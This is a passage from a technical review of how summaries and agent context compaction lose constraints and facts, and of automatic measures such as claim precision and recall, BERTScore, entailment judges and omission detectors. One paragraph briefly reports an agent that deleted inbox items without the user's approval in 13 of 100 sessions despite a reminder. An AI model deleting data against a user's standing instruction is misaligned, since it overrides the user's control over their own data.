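Some agents also keep notes on what they have learned, and these can disappear in the same way. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which a model rewrites all of its notes after each task. They used AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote them in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no notes.

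This case shows that notes can lose most of their content suddenly, though a single case doesn't show how often that happens. One rewrite removed more than 99% of the text, whereas texts in the experiments on repeated paraphrasing and summarising usually lost details over many rounds. The agent did worse with the short version than with no notes, possibly because it relied on advice that had become too vague.

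Zhang and colleagues' system, ACE, avoids rewriting the notes by storing them as separate numbered items. A model proposes additions, and an ordinary program merges them into the list without changing the other items. Average results on agent tasks were 10.6% better than with other methods, and updating the notes took 86.9% less time. However, the notes keep growing, so the agent has more text to process on each task. ACE limits the growth by using embeddings to find and remove duplicates. This risks removing notes that aren't duplicates, because two notes that differ only in a "not" or an "unless" can have very similar embeddings.

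### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Wang and colleagues added two sentences to Anthropic's prompt, telling the model to preserve every constraint that should govern later responses and to state each one explicitly. In the chat histories, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3 30B, but both models still lost most of the constraints.

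Keeping the constraints in a separate list worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5 9B, reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting constraint into the list, which the system attaches to every new summary. The list never passes through the summariser, so compaction can't damage it. It contained 90% to 95% of the planted constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. For every 100,000 tokens of history, the extra reading took 0.03 seconds when there was one user message and about 13 seconds when there were 257. The list resembles SemanticZip's untested proposal to keep binding conditions out of the compressor.

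However, the test was fairly easy for the extractor because the constraints all began with "For the rest of this session". The extractor is prompted to look for lasting instructions, ignore those that apply only to the current task, and discard doubtful cases. "Don't action until I tell you to" could be read as a lasting instruction or as part of the current task, and the researchers didn't try the extractor on the inbox. The paper doesn't report how many unnecessary items the list collects or describe a way to remove a rule that the user has withdrawn.

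Salle and colleagues compared ordinary summaries with four other compaction methods, and none reliably improved task scores. Some lowered scores for certain models. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus did about as well as before. Removing the agent's earlier reasoning before each summary lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same amount.

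When an agent compacts earlier, its history is shorter and the summary keeps more constraints. But the agent must also compact more often, and each new summary is another chance to lose a rule. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so they can't say which effect is larger over a whole session.

All of these remedies depend on the agent following the rule once it has it, and it failed to do so in 13 of the 100 inbox sessions with a reminder. The delete tool in that experiment worked without confirmation. Requiring the user to confirm each deletion would have prevented the unapproved ones regardless of what the summary contained, but it would also have interrupted the user every time the agent tried to delete something.

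## Automatic measures of changed and missing meaning

Most of the experiments described so far used a program or model to judge whether a text had kept its meaning, because people can read only a small share of the output. Some of these measures failed badly. BERTScore, for example, gave high scores to news passages that had lost nearly all their facts. Others are fairly good at finding added claims but can't find missing ones, and a condensation must have neither fault.

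### Claim precision and claim recall

A condensation needs two scores, one for what it adds and one for what it loses. Both require splitting the texts into single claims:

precision = claims in the short text that the source supports / all claims in the short text

recall = claims in the source that survive in the short text / all claims in the source

Unsupported content lowers precision, and omissions lower recall. A condensation should score 1 on both.

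The 54-word sentence about the inhaler trial makes six claims. The trial had 212 participants, they were adults, and their asthma was mild. The inhaler group reported fewer attacks than the placebo group, this difference was an average, and it had disappeared after six months. The 32-word condensation contains all six claims and no others, so it scores 1 on both measures.

The 16-word summary has a precision of 1 because the source supports everything in it. Its recall depends on how much credit the words "at first" receive, since they indicate that the benefit faded but not when. With no credit, the summary keeps one of six claims and recall is 0.17. With half credit recall is 0.25, and with full credit 0.33. Splitting the last claim in two ("the difference disappeared" and "it had gone after six months") removes the need for partial credit, but the summary then keeps two of seven claims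 and recall is 0.29. Recall figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers split their texts in the same way.

The drifted version, "The inhaler prevents night-time asthma attacks", makes one claim, which the source doesn't support. Its precision and recall are both 0.

A condensation can score high and still contain a serious error. If it says that patients "had" fewer attacks instead of "reported" fewer, one claim in six is wrong and both scores fall to 0.83. They would fall by the same amount if it gave the wrong number of participants. The list of failed claims is more useful than the score to someone correcting the text.

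### Word overlap and embeddings

The oldest measures compare words rather than claims. ROUGE counts how many words, or short sequences of words, two texts share. Researchers usually compare a summary with one written by a person, but they can also compare it with the source. The first column of numbers below shows the fraction of each version's words that also occur in the source, with each source word matching only once.

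| Version | Words found in the source | Claim precision | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| Condensation with "had" for "reported" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Summary | 0.63 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| Drifted version | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

The drifted version scores almost as high on word overlap as the condensation, and much higher than the accurate summary, which uses new words such as "group" and "first". Replacing "reported" with "had" does not change the score, because "had" occurs elsewhere in the source. Counting longer sequences of words would detect that change, but it would also penalise replacing "a smaller number of" with "fewer". Word overlap works best for detecting that large parts of a text are missing, which comparing lengths can often do too.

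BERTScore uses embeddings of individual words in their context. It pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, so "fewer" gets credit for matching "smaller". This makes it more tolerant of rewording, but a single wrong word barely changes the average over a long text. If one word in 300 has a similarity of 0.5 instead of 1, the score falls by less than 0.002, even if that word reverses the conclusion. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a text can score well on ROUGE, BLEU or BERTScore and still contain false statements.

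### Entailment models, questions and single claims

An *entailment model* estimates how likely it is that one text follows from another. *Faithful by Design* used a small entailment model to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. For each sentence of a summary, the model estimated the probability that the trial record entailed it, and the summary's score was the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5. This method can catch a reversed comparison made entirely of the source's own words, which word overlap would miss. But the model rates each sentence as a whole, so a long sentence with one wrong detail may pass. SummaC, an influential system from 2022, compared the source and the summary one pair of sentences at a time, which makes it hard to recognise when two source sentences together support a claim.

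Other measures use a program that writes questions about one text, answers them from both texts and compares the answers. QAFactEval, also from 2022, is a well-known example. Such measures are good at finding changed names and numbers. If the questions come from the source, the measures can also find omissions. For example, the question "How many adults took part?" can't be answered from the inhaler summary. These measures miss anything the questions don't cover, and a program is much more likely to write a question about how many people took part than about whether the result was an average.

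FActScore (2023) helped to popularise a third approach, which splits a text into single claims and checks each one. This catches one wrong detail in an otherwise correct sentence, but the splitting can itself change the meaning, for example by dropping "on average" from a claim that the inhaler group reported fewer attacks. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses whole sentences from medical records because a model that splits them into facts "can drop or alter clinical details". Checking claims separately can also miss a false link between them, such as a "because" that the source doesn't contain.

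The program must then decide whether two differently worded claims match. In their pilot study of shortened requests, Trukhina and Vashkelis gave 0.4 points if two claims had the same subject, 0.2 for the same relation, 0.3 for the same value and 0.1 for the same type. A total above 0.72 counted as a match. Suppose a traveller rules out a rental car and the rebuilt request allows one. Only the value differs, so the total is 0.70 and the program correctly rejects the match. Trukhina and Vashkelis also suggest trying a threshold of 0.65, at which the program would count the reversed instruction as preserved.

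A model judge can do any of these tasks, or read both texts and give a single verdict. It can recognise paraphrases and use context that a small entailment model would miss. Its performance depends on the model and on what the prompt asks for.

### Why most tests measure only precision

Tests of summaries usually look for unsupported content, commonly called *hallucinations*. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a typical method, in which a judge splits an answer into claims and calculates precision by dividing the number of supported claims by the total. The judge may also rely on general knowledge, so it could accept a true statement that isn't in the source. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) note in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that early measures of factual accuracy in long texts mostly neglected recall, the share of relevant facts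 that a text includes.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because a short text makes few claims and the checker only has to look for support for each one. Measuring recall means going through the whole source and, for a summary, deciding which claims belonged there. Models disagree about that. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two models grade the importance of the same medical details. The models' agreement was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written grading rules and a different pair of models, it was 0.66.

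Precision alone doesn't distinguish a condensation from a short, accurate summary, since both score 1. "A trial took place" would also score 1. A model can therefore raise its precision by saying less, or by copying a few sentences word for word. Recall is easier to define for a condensation than for a summary, because a condensation should keep every claim in the source, so nobody has to rank them.

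### How well checkers agree with people

Even for unsupported content, automatic checkers make many mistakes. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared them with human verdicts on four sets of summaries. One set, FaithBench, is deliberately hard. It contains ten summaries of each of 75 articles, chosen because earlier detectors often disagreed about them. The figures are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty summaries a checker catches and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing would score 50%.

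| Checker | Average of four sets | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (small detector), single claims | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| MiniCheck 7B (larger detector), whole summaries | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, single claims | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o, whole summaries | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, whole summaries | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | not tested | 84.0% |

Splitting summaries into claims helped most of the small detectors. The average score of AlignScore's larger version, for instance, rose from 58.3% to 65.2%. GPT-4o did better with whole summaries, perhaps because it could use the context that splitting removes, although the prompts also differed.

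Tamber and colleagues' own method, FaithJudge, shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. It caught 322 of 396 faulty summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones (13%). This is a clear improvement, but it works only for articles that already have annotated summaries. These judges are all old models, and current ones would probably do better.

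Other studies also found that automatic measures agree only partly with people. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which tested short highlights of hotel descriptions and reviews, the best measures had a correlation of 0.67 with human annotations, which accounts for about 45% of the variation (0.67 squared). Model judges marked too many errors or too few, depending on the model. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris nevertheless conclude in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) that model judges commonly agree with people better than other measures do.

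### Hallucination leaderboards

Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector, publishes the best-known ranking of models by unsupported content in summaries. For the current version of the ranking, models summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5.

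When Vectara launched this version, shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led with a rate of 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, but the ranking doesn't score what the summary leaves out, so it doesn't show which model writes the best summaries. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, but a summary may be short because it is well written or because it says very little.

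The detector's errors also affect the rates. If it wrongly flags 3% of sound summaries, a perfect model will have a measured hallucination rate of 3%. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, tested only an open version of the detector. The ranking uses a commercial version, which may be better.

FaithJudge also ranks models. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5 72B. These rates also measure precision, so neither ranking shows which model is best at condensing.

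### Generic measures against DELEGATE-52's programs

Laban and colleagues used 9,851 edited documents from DELEGATE-52, their round-trip editing test, to check whether generic measures could replace its specially written scoring programs. GPT-5.4 rated, from 0 to 100, how well each document matched its original.

Its ratings had a correlation of 0.634 with the programs' scores, which accounts for about 40% of the variation. Many of these cases were easy, however, because the edited document was far shorter or longer than the original. Among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, the correlations were lower:

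| Measure | Correlation with the programs' scores | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.474 | 22% |
| ROUGE-L and a comparison of characters | about 0.40 | about 16% |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 8% |

The paper's main text reports that generic measures explain at most 25% of the variance, but this is true only of these harder cases. The comparison is also unfair to BERTScore, which processed only the first 512 tokens of documents that were mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

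Word overlap gave low scores to documents with harmless rewording, while embeddings and model judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Undeserved high scores are worse for someone checking a condensation, because they give the checker no reason to look further.

The scores come from programs, though, not from people. A judge could notice every change to a recipe and still rate it differently, because it gave the tips less weight than the program does. The judge also gave one rating for a whole document, which is probably not the best way to use a model.

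### Finding what is missing

Omissions can be much more common than additions. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians checked 147 AI-written summaries of patients' records and flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. Even a perfect test of precision would have missed the omissions, which made up 90% of those faults.

Language models often fail to detect missing text, even when they can compare it with the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code, then gave models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on a score that combines precision and recall, with 95.4% on the numbers but only 30.9% on the code. When asked to find inserted lines instead, the three models tested found nearly all of them in the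 poems and scored at least 86.2% on the code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions because they process a text by relating its words to one another, and a missing line leaves nothing to relate to. Putting a marker wherever a line had been removed raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may be poor at detecting that a condensation has lost a single condition. An ordinary program that compares files could find deleted lines perfectly, but not once the text has been reworded.

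Fox and colleagues tested judges on reworded text, using notes of medical consultations, which AI tools now draft from what doctor and patient say. They made damaged copies of accurate notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They then measured how often a judge scored the damaged copy lower than the accurate one, counting ties as half, so guessing would achieve a rate of 0.50. Eight simple judges achieved rates between 0.79 and 0.94 on copies with an added or altered fact, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on copies with a fact removed.

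In practice a judge sees only one note and has to decide whether to flag it:

| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged accurate notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple judge that answers yes or no, asked about errors and gaps | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| List the facts first, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that does both, with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

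Changing the wording of the prompt or asking eight times made little difference. Replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with a list of facts from the conversation and a separate check for each helped. Fox and colleagues estimate that the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate checks for the rest. The long prompt contained the same procedure but worked only when the model could reason before answering. Both methods still missed most of the damaged notes. The researchers also chose the rules for flagging notes after seeing the data, so results might be worse on new notes.

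Dejl and colleagues got much better results by asking a model directly which facts an answer had left out. A person checked the output for 50 answers, and this method gave a fully correct list for 88% of them, compared with 66% for answering questions from both texts and 48% for comparing single claims with an entailment test. The direct prompt told the model to list the covered and the missing facts, which is close to what worked for Fox and colleagues. The task was also easier than finding one lost detail, because the background texts were known and the model mostly had to tell whether a response had left out one side of a conflict. With longer texts, the direct method sometimes failed to recognise the same fact in different words.

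Comparing every claim with every other also takes a lot of work. With R claims in the answer and C in the source, the method makes 2 × R × C + C × (C − 1) comparisons, which is 29,900 if each text has 100 claims. Asking a model whether each claim is contained in the other text as a whole takes only 200 questions.

Partial credit is a problem in practice too. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 2.9 million sentences from patients' records by how far a clinician's summary covered them. It labelled 5.9% as directly included and 30.5% as indirectly related, a label that can apply even when the summary omits the exact value or date. Their system counts both groups as covered, so "at first" would cover "gone after six months". This may suit a summary, but in a condensation it would hide the losses that matter most. GPT-5-mini's labels also agreed less well with two clinicians (0.45 and 0.41,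 on the scale where 1 is perfect) than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.65).

Another method avoids reading the summary for missing facts at all. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source, for instance "nearly three quarters" to "nearly two thirds", and measure how much less probable the summary becomes:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

S is the summary, X the source, X′ the altered source, and ℓ the average log-probability that a model gives the summary's words. If the summary includes the fact, altering the source should make the summary much less probable. If Δ is small, the summary probably leaves the fact out.

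On 80 pairs of summaries, one with a given fact and one without it, this measure gave the incomplete summary the higher omission score more often than an entailment model did (0.76 to 0.83, against 0.64, where 0.5 is chance). But rewording the fact in the source also changed the probabilities. Subtracting that effect from a simpler version of the measure lowered its score from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. The measure therefore depends partly on shared wording, which a condensation often changes on purpose.

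### Checking one important document

For a contract, a medical report or another important document, the evidence supports checking claims in both directions. A model should first list the source's claims without seeing the short version, so that the short version can't influence the list. Each claim should keep its qualifiers and include a quotation from the source. A person should then compare the list with the source, because any claim missing from the list will go unchecked.

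Next, the model should decide for each claim whether the short text states it fully, partly or not at all, and quote the words that do so. "Partly" needs its own label because of cases like "at first". Checking the short text's claims against the source in the same way finds unsupported content. It also helps to have a model or a person compare the two texts as wholes, since checking claims one at a time can miss a changed link between them. A person should settle every doubtful case and check all numbers, negations, conditions and exceptions directly, including those the model has passed.

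Fox and colleagues' low detection rates don't directly apply to this procedure. The researchers had to keep false alarms rare, partly because a good medical note may leave out much of a conversation. One simple checker in their study listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the accurate notes. That strictness is appropriate for a condensation, where every missing fact is a fault, and a person can review 20 false alarms for a single document. But nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on condensations, so its error rate is unknown.

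Some errors would still get through. In Fox and colleagues' test, both of the better methods failed when the damaged note still mentioned the removed fact somewhere else. That is harmless if the remaining mention is complete, since removing repetition is part of condensing, but the remaining mention may lack a dose or a condition that only the deleted sentence gave. A person who reads the final text may also miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and omissions. A list of claims would also leave out what a text only implies, such as the reviewer's opinion of Miss X's singing.
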